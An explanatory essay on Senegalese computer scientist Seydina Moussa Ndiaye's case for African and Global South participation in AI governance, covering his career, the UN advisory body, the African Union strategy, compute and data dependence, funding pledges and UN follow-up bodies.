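# Seydina Moussa Ndiaye's case for including Africa and the Global South in AI governance

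## Who is Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, and what is he arguing?

Seydina Moussa Ndiaye is a Senegalese computer scientist who teaches at his country's public online university. He sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in 2023 and 2024, and has advised the 55-member African Union on AI strategy. He argues that Africa must help write the world's rules for AI and learn to build and run its own AI, or live under systems and rules made by others. His best-known line is that the governance of AI "must be co-designed - not imposed - by all regions". Africa Soft Power, which hosted him at a conference in Nairobi, printed the line in its newsletter *AI, Inclusion, and Africa’s Voice in the Digital Future* (2025) and extended his complaint to the whole Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia that have had less say in international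 rules.

Ndiaye cares about rules made elsewhere because AI crosses borders. In an interview for Socialnetlink's *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l'IA* (2025), the May 2025 issue of a Senegalese technology magazine, he said that events in other parts of the world can affect Africa, and that certain rules have to be continental or even global because no country can make them alone. He is more cautious about regulation at home, and warns African legislators against copying strict foreign laws before they understand the technology and the local companies that use it. He would rather see Africa master AI and apply it to its own worst problems than compete with the technology giants in the short or medium term.

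Ndiaye directs part of his criticism at African governments. He told Socialnetlink that more than twenty of them have drawn up national AI strategies, but that they have been slow to carry them out and often have no plan for doing so. In several countries, he says, volunteer communities and sometimes companies are ahead of the state.

### From crop planning to public policy

Ndiaye studied mathematics and computing at Gaston Berger University in Saint-Louis, Senegal, and then at Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse, where he chose to specialise in AI in the 1990s. Other Senegalese students there thought databases or business computing a more sensible choice. France's national institute for agricultural research paid for his doctorate. His task was to make a computer work out the sequence of operations, such as sowing and fertilising, that a farmer should follow to manage winter wheat and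 rapeseed. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different decisions and improves them using scores for the results, and genetic algorithms, which keep the best of many candidate solutions and mix and alter them to produce better ones. As a postdoctoral researcher in Bordeaux, he designed a system to manage a stock of barley.

This background helps to explain why he thinks useful AI need not be the newest or largest kind. In an interview with Ula Rutkowska for Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, he said the technology of his doctorate "is still relevant today". He was talking about agriculture, where he thinks the tools are mature and the obstacle is a lack of political will and coordination. The remark does not apply to large language models, which he concedes are extremely expensive to build from scratch.

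Ndiaye then worked at two start-ups in Paris. At one, where everyone including the managing director received the same salary, he worked on software that rearranged a website or CD-ROM to suit each user's interests. The other, which Dassault Systèmes later bought, made AI for industry. He returned to Senegal in 2006.

Since then he has mostly built institutions. According to eLearning Africa's conference biography, *Seydina Ndiaye*, he spent ten years at Gaston Berger University and sat on the committee that set up the Virtual University of Senegal, now Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University, where he still works. He coordinated the purchase of Taouey, Senegal's national supercomputer. He is also president of the Senegalese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which had about sixty members in Senegal and abroad at the time of that biography. He now directs the research group ALIVE (AI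 Living Lab for Innovative and Viable Ethical Policies and Systems), according to Fudan University's *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye* (2026).

Ndiaye's largest practical project is FORCE-N, a free training and job-placement programme that his university started with the Mastercard Foundation in November 2021. It helps young people choose a digital occupation, earn a certificate in it and find work, and it offers employers half of a woman's pay for six months. The target is 70,000 jobs in six years, at least 70 per cent of them for women. At the end of 2024, just over halfway through, Ndiaye, who directs the programme, counted 23,599 young people it had placed in work or helped into better work. That is about a third of the target, and he expected the pace to pick up. Ndiaye also calls for capacity building, which means giving a country the skills, institutions and infrastructure to understand, build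 and govern AI. This is his own job, so he knows the difficulties first-hand and has a professional stake in the remedy.

### The UN advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in New York on 26 October 2023. In his remarks that day, published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways to use it for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The recommendations were to feed into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states were about to negotiate. The body's advice was not binding. Its members, including Ndiaye, served in a personal capacity, so he did not represent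 Senegal.

Sources disagree about the UN advisory body's size. UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, a January 2024 interview with Ndiaye, gives 38 members, as does Fudan University. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page gives 39, from 33 countries, whom the UN selected from more than 2,000 nominations. The launch-day list, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), also has 39 names, including Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology. The figure of 38 probably excludes him.

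Six of the 39 members are listed with an African country, and Ndiaye is the only one from West Africa. Two of the six, James Manyika of Google and Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, worked for organisations based in the United States. OpenAI and Microsoft each had a senior executive among the members too. Ndiaye was content with his fellow members at the time, telling UN News that the discussions were very open and that there were "no taboo subjects".

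After the body published an interim report in December 2023, it received, by Ndiaye's count, more than 300 written contributions and held over 40 consultations across all regions and 18 sessions with specialists. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, just before world leaders met in New York, and he says that its main recommendations went into the Global Digital Compact. The body's twelve months ended that October, and when Socialnetlink's interviewer addressed Ndiaye as a sitting member the following May, he began by correcting the mistake. Guterres had told the body's members at their first meeting that AI should be made by everyone and for everyone, and Ndiaye told Rutkowska that this principle guides all the groups he works with.

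### The African Union's strategy

While the UN body was at work, the African Union was preparing its own position. Its Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. Ndiaye describes the strategy as a way to give African countries a clearer view of the main opportunities and risks. He divides it into five areas with fifteen recommendations, which matches the text. The table lists fourteen of them under his five areas, following the document's chapters.

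| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Maximising benefits | AI in public services; AI in priority sectors such as farming, health and education; AI in private companies; support for start-ups |
| Building capacity | Datasets and computing infrastructure; skills and talent; research and innovation; reliable information and media literacy |
| Minimising risks | Ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security |
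| Investment | More public and private money for AI |
| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa; partnerships with other regions; a greater African part in global AI governance |

The remaining recommendation, a system of AI governance and regulation at regional and national levels, has its own chapter. Ndiaye sees investment and global partnerships as the two things that should make the rest possible. The African Union also gave its Commission, which is its secretariat, specific tasks, including a five-year implementation plan, African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks, and an annual conference on AI safety and security.

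His part in the drafting is harder to establish than his biographies suggest. Fudan University calls him a core expert on both a white paper and the strategy, which were separate documents. The white paper came from AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, and a panel of scientists that advises the African Union on new technology. They gathered African AI experts for a series of writing workshops that began in Dakar in May 2022. By the Kigali session, the organisers spoke of a finished continental strategy for heads of state to launch in January 2024, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023). AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa* (2023) reports that another session followed in Addis Ababa in August 2023. The resulting white paper, AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible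 Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), lists Ndiaye among 27 experts and researchers and in places refers to itself as the continental strategy.

The white paper and the strategy that ministers adopted in Accra had different authors. According to the African Union, its Commission formed a working group of member states and pan-African organisations to guide the strategy. The acknowledgements name several dozen contributors but not Ndiaye, although the African Union also thanks unnamed experts from member states. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, could not tell whether the development agency's drafting was part of the process that African ministers had begun in 2019 or separate from it. In the Socialnetlink interview, Ndiaye lists the white paper and the strategy as different documents and takes credit for neither. The documented claim is therefore that he contributed to the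 white paper. He may well have influenced the strategy, but the evidence for that comes from biographical notes.

Yilma and Wodajo also question what the strategy was for. They point to a speech in which Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, told ministers in Accra that the text would serve as an "advocacy" instrument in the negotiations over the Global Digital Compact. They think its main purpose was to put an African position before the UN, and that governing AI within Africa came second. If they are right, the strategy was itself an attempt at the co-designed rules that Ndiaye wants. But it was also planned to continue after the negotiations, as the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives an implementation period of 2025 to 2030.

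### Where he has made the case

Ndiaye makes his argument mostly in interviews, speeches and panel remarks, some in French and some in English. These are short and often edited by other people. The earliest substantial one is the January 2024 UN News interview, where he named "colonization" by large foreign AI companies as the biggest threat to Africa. The editors added the word "digital" in the headline; it does not occur in his printed answers. Maha Jouini, founder of an African centre for AI, uses the phrase "digital colonisation" in Expertise France's *AI has the most benefit in the complex environment of developing economies*, a joint interview with Ndiaye from March 2024. His answers there instead deal with computing power, energy, the cost of data and the need for states to test AI tools before people use them.

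Translation may also have made Ndiaye's meaning less clear. UN News quotes him as fearing tests on people "with chips or even integrated biotechnology elements that we improve", which is hard to follow. He explains the same worry more clearly in French, in the Socialnetlink interview. Someone who combines AI with biotechnology or nanotechnology to treat human beings may need a population for full-scale trials, and he fears that, without rules to stop them, unscrupulous people might choose Africans. That interview runs to about six magazine pages and is the best single guide to his views. Rutkowska's interview is nearly as useful, though Apolitical edited it and left it undated; it mentions a 2025 award list.

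Also in May 2025, he appeared at the Africa Soft Power Summit in Nairobi. Africa Soft Power's *Are You Saying “Please” to Your AI?* (2025) had advertised a panel there on AI sovereignty, which is a country's or region's ability to choose, build, run and regulate the AI it relies on. Journalists reported only fragments of what he said. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Experts advocate continental framework for sustainable growth at Africa Soft Power Summit* reports that he defined digital sovereignty as control of data and infrastructure together with "framing the technology in our own terms". African Business' *Creativity & Innovation* (2025) covers the same remark, but it is partner content and therefore weak independent confirmation. He also wrote an article for the summit's Insights Report, which Africa Soft Power (2025) launched that August. The "co-designed" line appears in the newsletter that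 promoted the article, with no indication of whether he wrote it in the article or said it on stage.

He made the argument in New Delhi in February 2026 and in Shanghai that July. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI February 17 Agenda* lists him on a New Delhi panel with Indian and Dutch foreign ministry officials. In the Senegalese press, he is easy to confuse with Ndiaye Dia, founder of the Institut des algorithmes du Sénégal, who makes a very similar case. In allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), a news agency dispatch of 5 October, Dia argues that Africa supplies data, markets and a testing ground for AI but is absent where others decide what AI is for. Socialnetlink profiled Dia in the same issue that carried Seydina Moussa Ndiaye's interview.

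Ndiaye's language has sharpened since 2024. On 24 September 2026, he told the American news programme Democracy Now! (*Colonial AI*) that African countries face "colonial AI". He compared colonial control of resources, knowledge and terms of exchange with what he sees in AI today.

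## What does he mean by digital colonisation, and can Africa reduce its dependence?

Ndiaye uses the word "colonization" for something companies could do to Africa without military force. He told UN News in January 2024 that large AI multinationals may impose their products across the continent and leave no room for local ones. The headline's phrase, "digital colonization", is a fair name for the situation he describes, in which foreign companies control a region's data, digital tools and skilled people, and local companies have little left to build with.

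Ndiaye argues that multinationals own most of the data Africa generates and develop their infrastructure outside the continent, where most African AI experts also work. To take an example he does not use, a Senegalese company building a tool to recognise crop diseases would lack the data, machines and experts that a foreign competitor would have. In May 2025 he also told Socialnetlink that there are already examples of African workers being exploited in data labelling, the work of tagging text and images so that AI systems can learn from them.

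Ndiaye's conclusion is a prediction, and someone could accept all his premises and still expect local companies to find room. Some already have. The magazine issue that carried his interview also featured Andakia, a Senegalese start-up that presents its assistant, Awa, as an AI that speaks its users' language, and Jàngat.ai, which makes custom AI for organisations. But such companies have very little funding. Okolo reports in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future* (2026) that African AI start-ups raised $14 million of the $47.8 billion raised worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, which works out to 0.03 per cent. It was probably a poor quarter, since News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) gives a total of more than $200 million over two years. But even twice the $14 million would be a tiny share for a continent with nearly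 a fifth of the world's people.

### Data, machines and people

Ndiaye gives no figures for his premises. The one about data is the hardest to check, partly because "own" is a loose word. A company can hold data and decide how to use it without legally owning it. The nearest available measure is data-centre capacity, and Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's total, according to News Ghana. African AI already depends on American, Chinese and European firms and on data centres in the Middle East, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. The study *Intelligence Artificielle et Cyber-colonisation* also treats foreign data centres as the means by which outsiders quietly impose dependence. Much African data is therefore probably stored abroad. It is less clear whether multinationals control *most* of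 it, because African banks, phone operators and ministries also hold a great deal.

The evidence is much better for compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. Okolo cites an analysis from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in which only about 5 per cent of African AI researchers can get the compute they need. About 1 per cent have suitable chips on their own premises and 4 per cent can pay for limited cloud access. The other 95 per cent rely on shared or free tools such as Google Colab. She also reports that 175 of the world's top supercomputers are in the United States, 47 in China, 41 in Germany and none in Africa.

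More chips would help only where there is power to run them. Africa generates 3 per cent of the world's electricity. South Africa and North Africa, with less than a fifth of the continent's people, account for 65 per cent of its power system, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Ndiaye has also seen that buying a machine is only a start. After he coordinated the purchase of the supercomputer Taouey, the French embassy set up a project with the Senegalese body in charge of the machine to bring it into use faster. In a May 2025 editorial, Socialnetlink was still asking for a supercomputer that works at all times.

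The figures on talent are too rough to settle whether most African AI experts are outside Africa, as Ndiaye claims. Okolo reports that the continent has about 1 per cent of the world's AI specialists, but the underlying estimates range from 5,000 to 62,000 people. They also count only people in Africa, so testing his claim would require a count of those abroad as well. Rose Dieng-Kuntz, the Senegalese researcher who inspired Ndiaye to go into AI, led work on the subject at a French national institute. Ndiaye himself spent his early career in France but then returned home, so a departure need not be a permanent loss.

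Ndiaye names no company and gives no wage when he discusses data labelling. The best-known case is from Kenya. In a January 2023 investigation for *Time*, Billy Perrigo found that people labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. This supports Ndiaye's statement that examples exist, but one contract from several years ago does not establish what labellers across Africa earn now.

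The comparison with colonial trade seems to fit African producers, who supply data and cheap labour for products that others design and sell, better than it fits African users. Colonial governments took land and labour by force, but nobody forces a student in Dakar to open ChatGPT. Foreign tools also do a lot of good. Without Colab and similar tools, most of the researchers in the UNDP analysis would have almost nothing to work with. Ndiaye could reply that users who can only choose among foreign products have little choice, and that they do not decide where the profits and engineering jobs go. This reply is good where no local alternative exists, but much weaker where people have tried a local product and prefer the foreign one.

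### Adapting other people's models

Ndiaye told Socialnetlink that dependence on the great technological powers is "very difficult" to avoid, but that Africa can reduce it a lot. His advice not to compete with the technology giants for now is mainly for governments. He thinks African companies should be very bold and offer solutions to the whole world while staying rooted in local markets. At least one investor has made a similar distinction between building on AI and competing to develop the most advanced models. Whitehead reported in *Enza Capital Launches Dedicated AI Africa Fund* (2026) that Enza Capital, a Nairobi venture firm, started a fund for African AI companies but will not back frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

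Ndiaye said the Chinese company DeepSeek shows that a country does not necessarily need the $500 billion of investment announced in the United States, or France's €109 billion, to make capable AI that solves African problems. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's savings because those sums are for national investment programmes, not a single model. The magazine's editorial, which Ndiaye did not write, gives DeepSeek's cost as $5.6 million. According to DeepSeek's technical report, that figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The company also had about 2,000 advanced chips for the run, far more than most African laboratories could hope to get.

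DeepSeek is more useful to his case as a supplier of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Ndiaye told Rutkowska that because building generative AI from scratch is expensive, it is more practical to customise open models with African data, which would also reduce bias. In the longer term, he wants Africa to fund research into other kinds of AI that need less computing power and data.

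A rough calculation, which is not Ndiaye's, illustrates how much less computation adaptation takes. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, a computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters, so training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. The example assumes a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, and a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second.

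| Stage | Text | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | about 2 million hours |
| Adapting the finished model | 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 133 hours |

Adaptation takes 15,000 times less computing than training this model from scratch. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) mentions 1.5 million hours of chip time, distributed with the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca. If those chips ran at the speed assumed here, all of that time would be enough for more than 11,000 adaptations, but not for training the model once from scratch.

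The calculation leaves out two important requirements: collecting the text and running the model once people start to use it. A billion tokens is easy to find in English or French, but for many African languages, collecting that much good writing could be harder than paying for the chips. In health, Ndiaye says that data is difficult to obtain and that Africa is still at an early stage in making laws to manage it. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so by the time it has handled 3 billion tokens, it has used as much computing as the whole adaptation did. A million people would reach that total with 3,000 tokens each. A popular model therefore needs a steady supply of chips and electricity, which most of Africa lacks.

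Even after a successful adaptation, the chips are still foreign, and often the data centre is too. Nearly everything the model learned still comes from its original training, on text that somebody else chose, since the added African text is only 1/15,000 the size of the original. The original developer also decided how the model splits words into tokens, which can make it slower and more expensive to use in languages that the developer neglected. The same developer decides whether to release another version, and under what licence.

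Open-weight models move the dependence elsewhere to some extent, but the new dependence is milder. A company that rents a model over the internet can lose access overnight or face a higher price, and it has to send its users' data to the supplier. Once the company has a copy on its own machines, the supplier cannot take the copy back or see the data it processes. The company could still lose access to the next model, but it would have time to look for another supplier. This is a real gain, and it matches the modest goal Ndiaye states.

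### Keeping data in Africa

Adapting models requires data, and Ndiaye wants a continental law to keep data collected in Africa on the continent. He told Rutkowska that Africans also have to use the data to build their own products, and that they need shared infrastructure, networks and laws that let countries exchange data. He wants to work at the continental level because "no single country can stand against big tech alone".

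Such rules, known as data localisation, could hurt the companies he hopes to help. A start-up that now rents cheap storage from a foreign cloud company would have to find it in the small African market, where electricity is often unreliable. A multinational can much more easily absorb that cost or build its own data centre in Africa, and it would still control whatever it kept there. Okolo sees a related risk in foreign investment, including Chinese projects, which can fill the shortage of data centres but leave foreigners in control of the machines that run African AI. A law about location alone would therefore do little about ownership, which was Ndiaye's original complaint.

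His version does avoid the worst form of the problem. If each of Africa's 54 countries required data to stay within its own borders, a company working in ten of them might need ten sets of servers. Under a single continental rule, it could use one. A rule covering only sensitive data would cost even less. Senegal aims to host all its sensitive data in the country by 2034 under a digital plan its president launched in February 2025, according to Socialnetlink. Ndiaye has not said in his interviews whether his law would distinguish between types of data. The distinction matters a great deal because health records and a shop's list of orders do not need the same protection.

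### Teaching people to make AI

Ndiaye thinks the technological powers owe their dominance to people who can invent new kinds of AI, and that African courses mostly train people to use existing ones. He says the courses follow the latest trends in machine learning and neglect the foundations of the field. He would teach the basics of AI in general from the first year of university or even in secondary school. He also criticises university researchers who treat research as a private affair and look only for students to help with it. He wants large teams from several disciplines and closer ties with companies.

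The best available test is a small survey. For *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) collected 156 online responses over about two months, mostly from students and staff, in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia. They chose whom to approach rather than sampling at random. Ghana supplied 57.8 per cent of the responses and men 64.2 per cent, and people aged 18 to 24 were the largest age group. Microsoft funded the work. The results are some evidence about the people who answered, particularly the Ghanaians, but much weaker evidence about Africa as a whole.

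The survey answers are consistent with part of Ndiaye's complaint. Ghanaians named machine learning most often when asked what their AI courses covered, with 38.7 per cent of mentions, followed by language processing and neural networks, which today are mostly machine learning too. In Kenya, machine learning made up half of the mentions, but only about eight Kenyans took part. Students had little practice, scoring 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4 for AI coursework or research and 0.98 for taking part in AI activities, although most people in the survey expected AI to shape their field within ten years.

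The respondents described more practical obstacles than Ndiaye does. About half mentioned the cost of fees, certificates or materials, nearly half did not know what programmes existed, and over a third had unreliable or expensive internet. When Aryee and colleagues asked what would help, 76 per cent chose internships and partnerships with industry, and 69 per cent chose better computers and laboratories. A better syllabus would not fix any of these problems. Ndiaye's training programme, FORCE-N, comes closer because it also gives a laptop and an internet key to every pupil in the last two years of Senegal's two least popular science streams.

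### Strategies that nobody carries out

African leaders now talk about AI much as Ndiaye does. In *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (2026), Ndege describes how governments have shifted their policies over the past few years from ethics, digital literacy and help for start-ups to sovereign data, cloud infrastructure, regional computing capacity and models for local languages. Ndiaye's complaint is about implementation, without which, he told Rutkowska, "we cannot truly talk about sovereignty". He wants every country to put one institution in charge of its AI strategy. It would have a clear mandate, raise money from the government and elsewhere, and coordinate the ministries.

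The number of strategies is uncertain. Ndiaye's figure of more than twenty is close to Okolo's, which includes looser policy frameworks, while News Ghana counts fewer than a dozen comprehensive ones. Many of the people these strategies are for do not know about them. In the survey by Aryee and colleagues, 69 per cent did not know whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, 17 per cent thought it had none and only 14 per cent said it had one. Yet more than half of the answers came from Ghana, which, according to News Ghana, had adopted a strategy for 2023 to 2033. Even if everyone who said yes was Ghanaian, about three-quarters of the Ghanaians either did not know of the strategy or thought there was none.

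Others who work on these strategies share this worry. In Ecofin Agency's *Africa Risks Becoming a Testing Ground, Not a Builder* (2026), Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, a consultant who contributed to Guinea's strategy, describes African strategies as underfunded and the institutions behind them as fragile. Ghana's strategy proposes an office to oversee its execution, which is close to what Ndiaye recommends. But his remedy depends on funding that he can only urge governments to provide.

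### The $60 billion fund

The largest promise of money came in April 2025, when a declaration backed by 52 African countries announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda. *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* (Khoza, 2025) reports that the money was to come from governments, companies and philanthropists. The declaration had no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising them. In January 2026 News Ghana described the fund as still "largely on paper". It also said governments might struggle to pay because public debt across Africa averaged 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, and more than twenty countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

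Twenty months after Kigali, there is no clear sign that the fund has paid for anything, although the organisation around it has moved faster. *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release on allAfrica, announced that Smart Africa, an alliance with 42 African heads of state on its board, had formally established the council in November 2025. Socialnetlink had earlier reported that the council would guide the fund's priorities. The council held its first in-person meeting at a trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (2026) lists the outcomes as coordinated policy, capacity building and partnerships, with nothing on the $60 billion. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and a partner launched another group to help the council's six working groups with practical problems.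 One of the six is about investment, but Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) does not mention the fund either.

Other proposals have meanwhile appeared alongside it. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched a separate $10 billion initiative at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. African Business' *From pilots to platforms* (2026) reports that some people there worried in private about the gap between conference pledges and what follows. In October the two organisations met in Abidjan to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). A month later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion plan (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund*, 2026).

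Even $60 billion would be less than Africa's general infrastructure needs in extra funding each year, according to an estimate given by News Ghana. It puts the annual shortfall, which includes the power and internet connections that AI relies on, at $68 billion or more. Some governments are making smaller plans on their own. Morocco wants a fund of 2.5 billion dirhams, about $256 million, to back start-ups and develop AI at home instead of importing it, according to Whitehead's *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups* (2026). That is less than half of one per cent of the sum announced in Kigali, but a single government is behind it and can be held to account if the money never arrives.

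## Why does he say that a seat at the table is not enough?

Even if all this money arrived, African countries would still have little say in the world's AI rules, which governments have mostly discussed in small groups. In a 2025 speech at RomeCup, a technology event in Rome for young people and educators, Ndiaye said that only seven countries take part continuously in the international efforts made so far and that 118 are left out. Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Global governance for artificial intelligence* gives the speech in English. His two numbers come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN advisory body's final report, but his wording is less precise than the report's count.

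### Seven countries and 118

The advisory body picked seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries were party to each. They were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
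- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024), which count as two initiatives

According to the United Nations text, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none. Ndiaye's version leaves out the other 68 UN members, which were party to at least one. The count also does not measure continuous participation, so a government that signed the Bletchley declaration and then lost interest in AI would still count as a party to it.

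The figure of seven results partly from the choice of sample. One of the initiatives is a statement by the G7, which consists of those seven countries, so no other country could have taken part in every initiative. The figure of 118 is more informative, especially when broken down by the UN's regional groups.

| Regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
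| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The advisory body deliberately left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Almost every country took part in those, so including them would have brought the 118 close to zero. The body also gave countries no credit for initiatives that only the African Union or the European Union joined on their behalf. To be exact, Ndiaye would have to say that by mid-2024, 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of seven selected initiatives outside the UN. That number still supports his complaint that the groups in which richer countries discuss AI have mostly left Africa out.

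### What became of the advisory body's proposals

The advisory body made seven recommendations, and Ndiaye has mainly promoted four: a scientific panel, a global policy dialogue, a capacity network and a global fund. The first three existed by December 2026.

The panel was partly modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Forty experts began three-year terms on the AI panel on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). They released a preliminary report on 1 July, and their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). The co-chairs, who include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, described the preliminary report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. Mila, the AI institute that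 Bengio founded in Montreal, says the next report will inform the second global dialogue.

The advisory body had wanted that dialogue to meet twice a year, but the first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and the second will be in New York in May 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes Geneva as the first international AI forum at which all 193 member states sat at the same table, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests attendance was less complete, reporting 2,200 participants from "over 100 countries". If the true number was much closer to 100 than to 193, dozens of governments had a seat but sent no one. At a follow-up meeting, participants asked for more openness about how the dialogue's agenda is set and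 for more than symbolic participation.

The fund has made the least progress. The advisory body wanted it to help pay for shared computing, datasets and testing tools in countries that could not otherwise get them. In the Global Digital Compact, governments only asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposed fund into account, as the UN's *Objective 5.9* records. His options included donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, bonds backed by future donor pledges, and debt relief for countries that commit to building AI capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

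UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that Guterres called for the fund in New Delhi in February 2026. Shared equally among the 118 countries, $3 billion would be about $25 million each. Five months later, in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre was still asking for the "proposed" fund to be established. The South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, so it would have had good reason to mention a fund that had opened. There was still no sign of one in early December. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, and the fund will then lose its most prominent advocate.

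### A network for countries that cannot follow the discussion

In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Ndiaye explained how the panel, the dialogue and the network fit together. The automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) garbles some names but is clear on the main points. He said the panel gives policymakers evidence about the opportunities and challenges of AI, and the dialogue brings all countries together to discuss them. But he added that while some countries understand what is going on, others attend and "don't understand all the trends, all the risks". The network is meant to help those countries understand AI and build their own ecosystems.

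Saudi Arabia and Kenya first called for the network during a UN General Assembly. Work began at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Senegal hosted a second meeting in Dakar at the end of January 2026. There, as Ndiaye remembered it, six centres adopted a cooperation framework. They also worked on an "offer sheet" listing the services each member centre can provide to the others. A centre in Guinea that needed a course for regulators, for example, could use the sheet to look for a centre that already teaches one. The sheet was still unfinished in February. The next step was a blueprint for countries that have no centre and want to build one.

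By then 14 countries had nominated institutions, six of them African: Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. China was on the list, but no G7 country was. The network formally began in Geneva on 5 July, the day before the dialogue, when representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the framework, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva*.

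The advisory body had also wanted the network to make computing power and training data available to researchers and entrepreneurs. So far, the clearest example of what a member can offer is a Saudi centre's online course, which takes 26 hours and leads to a Microsoft certificate. Abdurrahman Habib, who heads the centre, said in New Delhi that 6,000 women from more than 86 countries had completed it in the past year. The course is closer to training in using other people's AI, which Ndiaye criticises, than to the training in making AI that he wants.

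A version of the course for public servants is more relevant to his argument about the dialogue. According to Habib, more than 300 women in Kenya's foreign ministry have taken it. A diplomat who knows roughly how a model learns can follow a negotiation better, but she would need much more than an introductory course to challenge a company's account of its own safety tests.

### Does capacity have to come first?

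Ndiaye (2026), in *Meaningful participation requires building AI capacity first*, argued that "formal participation alone cannot produce a fair dialogue" between countries whose abilities in AI are far apart. He was answering a question at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, and a research centre at Fudan University published his answer. The centre may well have added the "first" in the title. In his answer, Ndiaye uses the word for the network's first responsibility, which is to help countries with fewer resources understand, build and govern AI. But he ends by saying that a fair dialogue between North and South will only be possible when more countries have the capacity to take part, which does seem to put building capacity before dialogue.

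He is right that unequal knowledge makes a negotiation unfair. Delegates who cannot judge a technical claim have to trust either the company making it or experts from a richer country. The shortage of experts also affects who gets a seat. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, a member of the UN scientific panel, said in New Delhi that it had probably been hard to find enough panel members from the Global South.

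The trouble with "capacity first" is that somebody has to decide when a country has enough. AI keeps changing, so a country could train people for ten years and be no closer to the leaders than when it started. Richer governments could agree with Ndiaye's answer, pay for some courses and still write the rules themselves. Colonial powers made much the same argument when they said their subjects were not ready for self-government. In 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected this, declaring that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

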